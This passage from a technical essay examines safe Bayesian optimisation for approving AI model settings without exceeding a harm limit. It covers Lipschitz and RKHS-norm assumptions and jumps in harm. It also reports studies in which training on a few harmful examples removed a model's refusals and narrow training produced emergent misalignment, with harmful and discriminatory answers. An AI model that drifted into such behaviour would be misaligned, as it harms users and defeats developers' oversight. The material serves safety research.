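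*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that GoOSE expands the approved set by the same rule as SafeOpt, so the argument for safety carries over. GoOSE's worst case is no better, since the wanted behaviour may lie at the far end of the reachable set, but in typical cases it can need far fewer samples. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a Mars rover finding a route that avoided slopes that were too steep. In 64 scenarios on maps of 16 sites, GoOSE found a first safe path with, on average, 30% of the samples needed by an earlier method that explored without a goal. It also converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions of one and two dials. But these experiments set β to 3 and used the model's intervals in place of a Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

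Goal-directed expansion seems to suit most AI developers better than full exploration, because they usually have a particular release in mind. However, it still can't cross a band of harmful behaviours.

### Getting past a harmful band

A developer who knows something about how harm changes with a model's settings may be able to show that no safe region is cut off from the others. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, assume that harm always rises with one dial, s, and that s = 0 is safe whatever the other dials are set to. From any safe combination, the developer can then turn s down to 0, change the other dials, and turn s up again without exceeding the limit. Every safe combination can therefore be reached from any other, so the algorithm can aim for the best safe behaviour overall.

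Their main example is drug dosage, since many drugs become more toxic as the dose rises. The assumption would be much riskier for steering strength, because the probability of a token can rise to a peak and then fall, as an earlier section described.

The other way across is to try an unapproved setting and stop before any harm occurs. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots. A robot's state changes gradually, so a computer can monitor it and intervene, whereas SafeOpt treats a violation as instantaneous and allows no intervention once a controller is running. GoSafe first runs SafeOpt as usual. It then learns which controllers are safe from which physical states, which gives it a collection of backups. Finally, it tries controllers from anywhere in the range, including unapproved ones, and switches to a backup as soon as the robot reaches the border of the states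 from which a backup is known to work.

The algorithm was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. It tuned two numbers in the controller, spending 20 iterations on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on learning about backups before it searched more widely. It had to interrupt most of the experiments in that wider search, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. A standard method that tolerates violations found a similar controller in 28 iterations with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 iterations with 7 failures in another.

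GoSafe runs unapproved controllers, so it follows the strict rule only if the harm limit applies to the whole run, including the backup. It also needs warning signs that appear before the harm, and a backup that still works when they appear. Even then, it may miss the best controller if that controller would briefly take the robot outside the states GoSafe has learned to recover from.

An AI agent that prepares a bank transfer could meet these conditions, because a monitor can block the transfer before the money leaves. A chatbot that streams its answer does not, because once the user has read a dangerous sentence, restoring a backup can't undo that. The developer could hold each answer until a classifier had checked it, but safety during the test would then depend on the classifier.

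### What each extra dial costs

A few tests can cover the whole range of one dial. The number of tests needed grows exponentially as dials are added, at least for certificates that rely only on L.

Suppose there are d dials, each running from 0 to 1, and define the distance between two combinations of settings as the largest change in any one dial (the *maximum norm*). Suppose also that each test result is far enough below the limit to approve every combination within a distance of 0.1. One test then approves at most a d-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2, whose volume is 0.2^d. The full range has a volume of 1, so covering it takes at least 1/0.2^d = 5^d tests.

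| Dials | Minimum number of tests | Outputs, at 34,500 per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 172,500 |
| 2 | 25 | 862,500 |
| 4 | 625 | about 21.6 million |
| 8 | 390,625 | about 13.5 billion |

Twenty dials would take about 95 trillion tests. These figures are too low for staged approval, because they assume the most efficient layout, which puts neighbouring tests 0.2 apart. In staged approval, each new test must lie inside the approved set, and so within 0.1 of an earlier test. With a single dial, this raises the minimum from five tests to nine. Steps also get shorter near the limit. If they were all half as long, even the most efficient layout would need 10^d tests for d dials.

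The calculation assumes that the developer wants to approve everything. Under the maximum norm, opposite corners of the range are a distance of 1 apart, however many dials there are. If every test on the way allows a step of 0.1, ten tests are enough to approve one chosen corner. This is a strong reason to expand towards a goal, provided the developer knows which corner to choose and no harmful band lies in between.

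A Gaussian process can need fewer tests than this count suggests, because each result also informs the estimates at other points. But with an ordinary kernel, this advantage shrinks as parameters are added. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes safe Bayesian optimisation, which includes SafeOpt, as typically "limited to a few parameters". According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024), these algorithms may struggle to expand the approved set at all beyond about 10 parameters. No computer can store a fine grid in that many dimensions, and on a coarse grid the next point may be too far from the tested points to approve.

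### Using structure to reduce the cost

To handle more dials, a developer has to assume more about how they affect harm. For example, the developer could assume that total harm is a sum of separate functions, one for each dial, and then vary one dial at a time. In the ideal case, with eight dials and five tests for each, 40 tests would replace 390,625, although the measurement errors would add up.

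Two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, one setting might control how much chemical detail a model gives, and another how readily it answers anonymous users. Reviewers who assume that the effects of the two settings simply add up could approve increasing both without testing the combination.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, allow for this by adding terms for pairs and larger groups of dials. Their method, SafeCtrlBO, is meant for roughly 6 to 20 connected parameters, and they call its advantage "conditional rather than universal". If only small groups interact, their bound on the information gain depends on the size of the largest group and the number of groups. But the number of tests their theorem gives for the expansion stage is still a product over all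 the dials, so it grows exponentially with the number of dials.

In 100 simulated runs on each of three problems, with 2, 6 and 10 parameters, SafeCtrlBO never crossed the safety threshold. A method that ignored safety crossed it 12,557 times in 20,000 tests on the 10-parameter problem. The researchers then used SafeCtrlBO to tune six settings of a real electric motor in five runs of 100 tests. The best performance score rose from 11.7 to 28.8, but there were 39 threshold violations. Most were drops below a minimum performance level, which the researchers treat as a soft limit, and they observed no damage from excessive current. The motor experiment also included interactions among all six settings, which the researchers say weakens the method's theoretical advantage.

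Another approach is to search a smaller space. Stenger and colleagues cite robotics research that used simulations to design a kernel, which reduced the search from 50 parameters to 2. This works only if the simulator captures whatever causes the harm. Low-dimensional adapters, covered in a later section, similarly reduce the number of values that language-model training adjusts.

Wei and colleagues go furthest in this direction with HdSafeBO, an algorithm that compresses the parameters with a map meant to preserve distances and searches only near the best safe point found so far. In one simulation, they compressed the 3,575 parameters of a controller for arm and hand muscles to 325. If the map places two controllers close together when they behave quite differently, the safety estimate can be wrong.

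HdSafeBO also drops the strict rule and requires only that each test be safe with some chosen probability. If that probability is below one half, it can approve settings based on the optimistic end of the interval. On random functions with 1,000 parameters, about 40 of which mattered, 81% of its samples were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for the alternatives. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points.

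The method did much better with a paraplegic patient who had an electrode array implanted over the spinal cord. Starting from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge, the researchers ran 504 more trials over a month and improved control of seven of eight target muscles. Three configurations were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no injury or pain. But clinical knowledge had already narrowed the range of configurations, and Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm's optimism may lead to more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

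## What happens when the assumed smoothness is wrong?

The approvals on the medical dial were sound because harm never rose faster than L = 0.20 allows. Suppose instead that harm rises by 0.5 per unit beyond x = 0.30. The developer still tests at 0 and 0.30, gets the same bounds of 0.04 and 0.06, and approves settings up to 0.50. But the true harm at 0.30 is 0.05, so at 0.50 it is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Every approved setting above 0.40 exceeds the limit of 0.10, and the developer will run one of them in the next test, at 0.50.

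A more cautious developer might set L at 1.0. The first step then shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. Even if harm rises as gently as in the original example, approving 0.50 takes about 14 tests instead of two, or about 483,000 outputs instead of 69,000. If the dial could move only in notches of 0.1, the approved set would never grow.

Setting L too high wastes tests or stops the expansion, but setting it too low is worse because the developer may discover the mistake only by running an unsafe setting.

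### Tests can refute L but not confirm it

L can be estimated from the test results, but early estimates can be far too low. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies a rule that uses the smallest L consistent with the data, and shows that this estimate converges to the true constant as data accumulate. The true harms at 0 and 0.30 are 0.03 and 0.05, so an estimate from those two settings would be about 0.067. With that value as L, the test at 0.30 would lead to approval of settings up to 0.90, where harm would be 0.35.

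L is the steepest slope anywhere on the dial, and an untested stretch could always be steeper than the tested ones. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, therefore rules out estimating an upper bound on L while some settings remain untested. The data can instead provide a lower confidence bound, a value that the true L exceeds with high probability. Keslin proves that this bound converges to the true L, assuming the tester draws settings at random from a fixed distribution. To learn about the whole dial this way, a developer would have to run settings that nobody has approved.

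Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from data when strict safety is required, because the process is circular. To find out how steeply harm rises between 0.30 and 0.50, the developer has to run the model in that range, but needs L to know whether that is allowed.

A lower bound on L can still show that the assumed value is too low. Suppose the developer approves settings up to 0.50 but tests next at 0.38, where the true harm is 0.09. If the results at 0.30 and 0.38 are 0.05 and 0.09, each accurate to within 0.01, harm has risen by at least 0.02 over a distance of 0.08. The slope is therefore at least 0.25, so L = 0.20 must be wrong, and the developer has learned this without exceeding the limit. Taking shorter steps than the rule allows is an easy precaution, but it fails if the steep stretch is short and begins just after the last test.

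Otherwise, L has to come from outside the tests. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating it from a sensitivity analysis or simulation data. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is probably a sealed test environment with simulated users, where a harmful answer reaches nobody. L would be only as accurate as the simulation.

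### When the confidence bounds are too narrow

SafeOpt can approve unsafe settings even with a correct L if the multiplier β is too small. Calculating a valid β requires an upper bound B on the harm function's RKHS norm, which measures the function's complexity. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that calculated β properly instead of using a shortcut such as β = 2.

To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, so they knew the correct value of every constant. For each function, they chose a safety threshold that made part of its range unsafe, calculated L from the function, and added a 10% margin to L. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run and fresh measurement noise each time.

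On the function where SafeOpt did worst, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 broke the safety limit. With a valid β, calculated from the true norm and a permitted failure probability of 1%, none did. When they used the same formula but understated the norm as 2.5, 1,338 runs broke the limit. The results for all 100 functions were as follows:

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
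|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm understated as 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm overstated as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance measures how far the recommended setting got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

The understated norm is the most worrying case because its average failure rate of 0.859% is below the permitted 1%, so a developer who tried the algorithm on varied test problems could easily conclude that it was working as promised. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function whose norm is within the stated bound, but on one of these functions the failure rate was 13 times the permitted rate. The developer has only one real harm function and can't tell in advance whether it is one of the difficult ones.

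The table also helps explain why people use the shortcut. Even with the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never got started, and doubling the norm raised that to more than two thirds. A developer also cannot choose β by trial and error, because a trial with too small a β may itself break the limit. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the strict rule does not allow a tuning phase.

The kernel's length scale, which sets how quickly harm is assumed to vary, can cause the same problem. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, it again broke the limit in some runs. Stenger and colleagues note that many researchers fix such settings in advance, but that it isn't always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

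### Why the RKHS norm is so hard to know

The RKHS norm is a single number that depends on the height of the harm curve, all its bends and the developer's choice of kernel, so the developer can't calculate the norm just from knowing how fast harm can rise.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives figures that show how much a function's RKHS norm depends on the kernel. For x between −1 and 1, the curve sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 with one kernel from the widely used Matérn family, 21.2 with a smoother one and 64.7 with a still smoother one. The curve's steepest slope is 2π, or about 6.3, whichever kernel the developer uses.

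Some curves have no finite norm. In the altered medical example, harm suddenly starts rising faster at x = 0.30, so the curve has a corner there. Its L is 0.5, but the kernel from the earlier sections, exp(−s²/(2l²)), admits only functions without corners, so no value of B is large enough for this curve.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed several exact formulas for the norm, looking for one that a practitioner could use. For some kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that grows when the function has fast oscillations. This helps with intuition, but to calculate the norm this way the developer would need to know the strength of every oscillation in the harm function, which amounts to already knowing the function. Other formulas use exact function values at more and more points, but finitely many points give only lower bounds. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, in realistic cases, nobody can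 currently derive an upper bound on the norm from ordinary prior knowledge.

### Approving without the Gaussian process

Their solution is to leave the norm out of the safety decision. In Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, the developer supplies L and a number E, the most by which any test result can differ from the true harm. After a test at x gives the result y, LoSBO approves every x' for which

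y + E + L · d(x, x') ≤ h.

The proof takes one line. The true harm at x is at most y + E, and it can rise by at most L · d(x, x') on the way to x', so

H(x') ≤ H(x) + L · d(x, x') ≤ y + E + L · d(x, x') ≤ h.

As with SafeOpt, the argument then repeats from round to round, but it does not depend on β, the norm or the kernel. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which approved setting to test next, but a bad model can only lead to a poor choice of test. The developer can therefore adjust β freely, even in the middle of a run. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than very probable.

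In the same experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 never broke the limit, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to get started. Its final performance was 90.90%, better than the 82.45% for SafeOpt, even though SafeOpt had the correct norm and every other constant it needed. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which a developer can't do. If L is wrong, LoSBO is no safer than the basic expansion step, and it would also approve 0.50 in the altered medical example.

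LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee that the approved set will eventually cover everything reachable. The proof of that guarantee needs the same Gaussian process to choose the tests and to approve the settings. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they never saw this happen. A clear disadvantage of LoSBO's formula is that it uses each result separately and adds the full E every time, whereas SafeOpt can combine many nearby results into a narrower bound.

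The noise must also have a known limit, E, which is a bigger problem for a chatbot than it may seem. If the model's true harm rate at some setting is 9%, a batch of 34,500 outputs could, by extraordinary luck, contain no harmful ones, and the measured rate would be wrong by 0.09. An E large enough to cover this case leaves almost no room under a harm rate limit of 0.10. In practice, the developer would probably use Hoeffding's inequality to set E = 0.01. The rule then becomes the basic expansion step from the original medical example, and its guarantee again holds only with high probability. A later section covers what can replace E when the noise has no upper limit.

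A safe setting can look unsafe in a test. With E = 0.01, LoSBO might approve a setting whose true harm is 0.095, and a test of it could return 0.105. A monitoring system might then shut the model down even though the setting is safe. To prevent such false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E in the approval rule, as they did in their experiments, though this makes the steps shorter.

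The proof also holds if the noise limit differs between settings, or if L · d is replaced by any continuous function of distance that starts at zero and keeps increasing. With such a function, harm may rise extremely steeply over short distances, as long as it doesn't jump. The approved set consists of the starting set and a ball of radius (h − E − y)/L around each tested setting. Fiedler and colleagues use this in a variant that searches inside each ball separately, so it needs no grid and can handle more dials than SafeOpt.

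Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety limits at once and used it to tune the steering controller of a real self-driving car. The car got better at following its planned path without leaving the track or breaking any other limit. In simulation, the method did about as well as SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several limits. Menn and colleagues accept that nobody can prove assumptions of this kind, but argue that practitioners must at least be able to judge whether they are realistic. An engineer can judge how strongly a steering parameter affects a car's position, but it is harder to make this kind of judgement about harm from a chatbot.

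### Estimating smoothness from data

Other researchers have kept the Gaussian process and tried to learn the norm from test results. They face a difficulty similar to the one with L, because finite data give a lower bound on the norm and safety requires an upper bound. A computer can find the function with the smallest norm among all those that pass exactly through the data points. The true function also passes through those points, so its norm must be at least as large.

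Wenzel and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking how the smallest norm grows as they add points and extrapolating to its limit. Their theory gives the rate at which the remaining gap closes, provided the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. On test functions with known norms, using up to 513 points, the estimates were very accurate. They write that the estimate designed as an upper bound never fell below the true norm, but for the sine curve with the first kernel, their table lists an estimate of 4.49873 and a true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that the estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound.

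The method also needs exact values on a dense grid across the whole range. A computer can provide them if the function is an existing controller that it can evaluate freely. In staged approval, getting these values would mean running every setting before approving any.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during the search itself. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

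1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the test results so far, allowing for noise. Each is a sum of many kernel-shaped bumps with random positions and heights.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts the norms by size.
3. It discards some of the largest, at most about 80 of the 1,000 in their experiments, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A separate estimate from a neural network can raise this value but never lower it.

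The new assumption is that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the simulated functions. It replaces the assumption that the developer knows B. If the new assumption holds, the true norm is unlikely to exceed nearly all of the simulated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed and that nobody can sample from whatever process produced it, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about which functions are likely. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), also learned the norm from data, but it assumed only that the simulated norms exceed the true one on average. Tokmak and colleagues consider that assumption harder to interpret because it is unclear which functions satisfy it.

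The smoothness assumption matters most outside the approved set. Inside the set, the simulated functions have to match the test results, but beyond the last test their shape depends mainly on how the developer chose to generate them. If real harm rises sharply just past the last test and the simulated functions rarely do, the estimate of B will probably be too low where an error is most dangerous.

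The algorithm understated the norm for two of 200 artificial functions, well within the permitted 10%. But those functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so this check mostly covered cases where the assumption was nearly true. The other tests are more convincing. In six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk, the algorithm improved performance every time without breaking the limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit when the guessed norm was small, for example by crashing the lander. When the guess was large, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum controller over 30 rounds using only safe tests.

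The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. At the experiments' settings, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, with a further 1% allowance for unlucky simulations. Simulating more functions can make the guarantee stricter, and this takes only computing time. By the paper's formula, reducing the 10% allowance for an understated norm to 0.1% would take at least about 6,600 functions per round. But this helps only if the assumed distribution is right.

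A wrong length scale needs a different remedy. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) estimates a range of plausible kernel settings from the data, then widens the confidence bounds to cover all of them. In numerical tests, these bounds did better than those of a standard Gaussian process. The developer doesn't have to know the right kernel settings, as long as the range contains them.

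Some newer work still treats the norm as known, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), which relaxes the usual assumption about noise.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the norm nor L. The method simulates complete functions that fit the data, takes the highest and lowest simulated values at each setting as the bounds, and approves settings whose bounds stay on the safe side of the limit. With 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 simulated functions, but a refinement that counts how many functions determine the bounds needed 674 in its final round. The developer must assume that the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones. This distribution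 can include functions with jumps if the developer expects them.

They describe existing ways of bounding L or the norm as either heuristic or valid only on average over functions, and their own guarantee also holds only on average. This is a risk because a low average failure rate doesn't rule out a high rate on a particular function. With the understated norm in the table above, the average was below 1%, but 13% of runs on one function were unsafe. Their theorem also covers each round separately, and at the experimental settings it permits a 10% chance of an unsafe test in every round. Over the 20 rounds of their pendulum experiment, those chances add up to more than 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole run, although every test in it was safe. They leave for future work how well the method performs when the assumed distribution is wrong.

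## What if a small change to a model causes a large change in harm?

A large enough L can allow for any steep rise in harm, but if harm jumps, the Lipschitz condition fails for every L. Suppose the medical dial works by adding instructions to the model's prompt, and at one setting it adds "you may state doses". Just below that setting 5% of answers contain a dangerous error, and just above it 30% do, so harm rises by 0.25 over an arbitrarily small distance.

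### Tests on one side of a jump

If harm might jump at an unknown setting, no number of tests on one side of the jump can certify a setting on the other. Suppose the developer has approved settings up to 0.30 and wants to approve 0.50. Harm could be 0.05 at every setting, or it could be 0.05 up to 0.42 and 0.30 beyond that.

Tests at or below 0.30 produce any given set of results with the same probability whether 0.50 is dangerous or perfectly safe. An approval rule that relies only on those tests must therefore approve 0.50 equally often in both cases. If the rule has at most a 0.001 probability of approving 0.50 when it is dangerous, it also has at most a 0.001 probability of approving it when it is perfectly safe. More tests at 0.30 would not help distinguish the two cases, because they would only give a more precise estimate of a number that is the same in both.

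The same argument applies to a jump at 0.301. Tests on both sides of an untested setting don't help either if harm can jump up and then back down between them. Fiedler and colleagues remark that the problem needs some restriction on the unknown function, and these two cases show why. Restrictions other than smoothness can also help. If harm never falls as the dial goes up, a safe result at 0.30 means that every lower setting is safe too, even if harm jumps. But it doesn't show that any higher setting is safe, and those are the settings the developer wants to use.

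### Weaker conditions that still allow expansion

As the previous section mentioned, the safety proof also works with limits other than L · d. Let φ(d) be the most that harm can rise over a distance d, so that

H(x') ≤ H(x) + φ(d(x, x')).

The developer then approves x' if u(x) + φ(d(x, x')) ≤ h. Mathematicians call φ a *modulus of continuity* if it shrinks to zero as the distance does.

The main example is *Hölder continuity*, where φ(d) = C · dᵃ for some exponent a between 0 and 1. With a = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition, while smaller exponents allow harm to rise infinitely steeply at a point. With C = 0.20 and a = 1/2, harm can rise by at most 0.20 across the whole dial, the same as in the original example. But over a distance of 0.01 it can rise by 0.02, ten times as much as in that example.

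A test now approves everything within a distance of (room ÷ C)^(1/a), where the room is h − u(x):

| Room left under the limit | Step if a = 1 | Step if a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.0056 |

If the confidence bound rises evenly between the values in the original example, approving 0.50 takes 17 tests instead of two, or about 587,000 outputs instead of 69,000. Progress is slowest near the limit, because halving the remaining margin now cuts the step to a quarter of its size. The expansion still approaches 0.62, but getting halfway there from 0.50 takes 21 rounds, where one round was more than enough before. The expansion could not start at all if the dial moved only in increments of 0.1.

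A developer can allow for small jumps in harm. Let J be the most harm that all the jumps between any two settings can add in total, and use φ(d) = J + L · d. With J = 0.03 and L = 0.20, the first test approves settings up to 0.15. The allowance doesn't build up from round to round, because each new test includes the effect of any jump already passed. But expansion stops once the bound reaches 0.07, at a setting of about 0.38, because there is no longer room for a jump of 0.03. No allowance would help with a possible jump of 0.25, because it is larger than the harm limit itself.

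Knowing where the jumps are is more useful. Suppose the model gains access to a drug database at 0.40, and harm is otherwise smooth. The developer can expand up to 0.40 with the usual rule and then stop. Beyond 0.40, the developer needs a separate starting set, perhaps from an earlier deployment or a sealed test environment. This works only if the list of jumps is complete. Tool permissions and prompt instructions are written down, so a developer can probably list them, but the jumps that training might cause are much harder to list.

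### Do language models jump?

The idea that safety can collapse suddenly comes in large part from Peng, Chen and colleagues' *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each size of change, they gave each model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase. Each model stayed safe within some distance of its original weights, a region they called a "safety basin". Beyond that region, the drop in safety was "as steep as a step function".

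Training on harmful examples moved the models out of the basin. On a larger set of 520 requests, LLaMA2-7B-chat complied with 0.2% before training and 85.2% after five passes through ten harmful examples. Training it on 100 harmful examples together with 100 safe ones left compliance close to zero.

The scoring could produce a sudden jump even if the model changed smoothly. The model always chose its most likely next token, and the score recorded only whether a refusal phrase appeared. The probability of refusing could fall from 99% to 51% without affecting the score, and a further fall to 49% could then change it.

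Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also found basins when they marked each answer as a success or a failure, but the curve was smooth when they used a benchmark based on the probabilities the model gives to answers. Even the success-or-failure scores sometimes fell in stages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score went from 0.74 to 0.54, 0.45, 0.11 and 0 over four equal increases in noise. The researchers doubt that scoring explains everything, because inside the basin the model often reworded its answers and still got them right.

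Random changes are also a poor guide to training, which moves the weights in a particular direction. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as a region where the harm score stays under a threshold along two random directions, so its definition has this limitation. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction instead, a small movement destroyed every ability they measured, so L has to cover that direction as well.

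Another possible source of jumps is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to questions that weren't about programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each model before and after training, using 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

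The researchers tested only the start and end of each training run, and ran each combination once, so these figures show how large the change can be but not how suddenly it happens. The results also depend heavily on how harm is measured. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions commonly used in earlier studies, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the same scale, which a developer using only those questions would have missed.

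In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct give risky financial advice, and tested the model every 25 training steps. The share of misaligned answers rose quickly. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported that the path of the adapter weights turned sharply as misalignment set in, but Rao and colleagues found no turn that reliably predicted misalignment. They saw one spike around step 200, but it did not match the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases.

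Here too, the scoring may have made the change look faster than it was. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and only coherent answers rated below 30 counted as misaligned. A coherent answer's rating could therefore fall from 90 to 31 without affecting the count, and a further fall to 29 would then make it count as misaligned. The tests were also 25 steps apart, so they can't distinguish a jump from a steep rise between two tests.

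In the same study, 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to fix the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the protection disappeared.

Other evidence points to gradual change. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained 760 versions of four models, varying the harmful share of the data from 0% to 100%. They measured how closely each change in the weights resembled the change from purely harmful training. The resemblance rose steadily with the harmful share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. The relationship was also close to a straight line, which matters because rank correlations only measure whether two quantities rise together, so they can't rule out a sudden jump.

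The link with behaviour was weaker. Across 300 versions, the same measure had rank correlations of 0.716 to 0.931 with the success rate of attacks on the model, so harm could still change suddenly. Each of the 760 versions also came from a separate training run, so the smooth trend doesn't show what happens from one step to the next. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) follows a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it trains on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's confidence in the words associated with safe replies fell steadily, and its safety rate declined too.

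*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a threshold in GPT-4o, but it covers only five proportions of correct data, too few to tell a threshold from a steep slope. The paper also contradicts itself on whether 10–25% bad data does any damage.

On balance, the probabilities inside these models seem to change continuously, though sometimes very fast, and much of the apparent suddenness comes from the scoring. But users will still see a sudden change if the released model always gives its most likely answer. None of the studies provides a value of L or φ that a developer could safely use.

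### A distance that makes harm smooth

The developer can compare what the two models would write instead of asking how harm depends on the weights. For a single input, the distance between policies from the first section is called the *total variation distance*, and it is the largest gap in the probability of any set of outputs. If the old policy refuses a request 97% of the time and the new one 93%, the distance is at least 0.04.

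Suppose every output y has a harm score ℓ(y) between 0 and B. For an old policy π and a new policy π', the difference in average harm is

H(π') − H(π) = Σ ℓ(y) · [π'(y) − π(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Let A be the set of outputs that the new policy makes more likely. Every term outside A is zero or negative, so leaving those terms out can't make the sum smaller. Inside A, each score is at most B. Therefore

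H(π') − H(π) ≤ B · [π'(A) − π(A)] ≤ B · TV(π, π'),

where TV is the total variation distance. Swapping the two policies gives the same limit on a fall in harm. With many inputs, the result holds for the average distance over those inputs.

With this distance, harm always has Lipschitz constant B, so the developer only has to assume the harm function's range. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" can have completely different harm scores even though they differ by one character. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, the old policy's bound is 0.04 and the limit is 0.10. The developer can then approve every policy within an average distance of 0.06 of the old policy. Harm with no upper limit needs other methods, which the next section covers.

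The drawback is that the bound treats every change in wording as a possible change from harmless to maximally harmful. A model that begins every answer with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" is at the maximum distance of 1 from its predecessor, even though it is no more dangerous.

### How small differences add up

Language models write one token at a time, and small differences accumulate over a long answer. Suppose that after any given text, the two models' probabilities for the next token are within a total variation distance of ε. Imagine both models writing an answer side by side from shared random draws. One can arrange the draws so that, as long as the texts match, the models pick the same next token with a probability of at least 1 − ε. After n tokens, the two answers are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The distance between the policies for whole answers is therefore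 at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 2,000, that is 0.86.

| Tokens in the answer | Largest distance if ε = 0.001 | Value of ε that keeps the distance within 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.0006 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.00003 |

The formula describes something that can happen in practice. Suppose the old model never starts a dangerous sentence, while the new one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one at each token. If answers are 2,000 tokens long, 86% of the new model's answers contain at least one dangerous sentence. If one such sentence makes an answer count as harmful, harm rises from 0 to 0.86.

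Two real models may differ much less than this, because both are almost certain about many of the tokens. The developer can account for this by adding up the actual differences at each token of an answer. The distance between the policies is at most the average of this total over answers that the old policy writes. To estimate this average, the developer collects answers from the approved model and calculates the probabilities the new model would give to each next token. This fits the strict rule because the new model doesn't have to write anything. The estimate still needs a confidence bound, and the developer must add that bound to the one on the old policy's harm.

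The method suits short outputs best. A model that answers "approve" or "refer to a doctor" can change noticeably and stay within 0.06, but a model that writes long reports can hardly change. A later section covers limits on the likelihood ratio, which are another way to control how far a model departs from a safe policy.

### Sampling or always taking the top output

Harm changes smoothly with the policy when we measure the distance between policies by total variation. But a slight change in the weights may still change the policy abruptly, depending on how the model chooses its outputs.

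Suppose a model's answer to some request depends on its first token, which begins either a refusal or a harmful reply. A small change in the weights lowers the probability of refusal from 51% to 49%. If the model samples its tokens, the policy moves by a distance of 0.02 and harm on that request rises by 0.02. If it always picks the most likely token, the policy moves by a distance of 1 and harm rises from 0 to 1.

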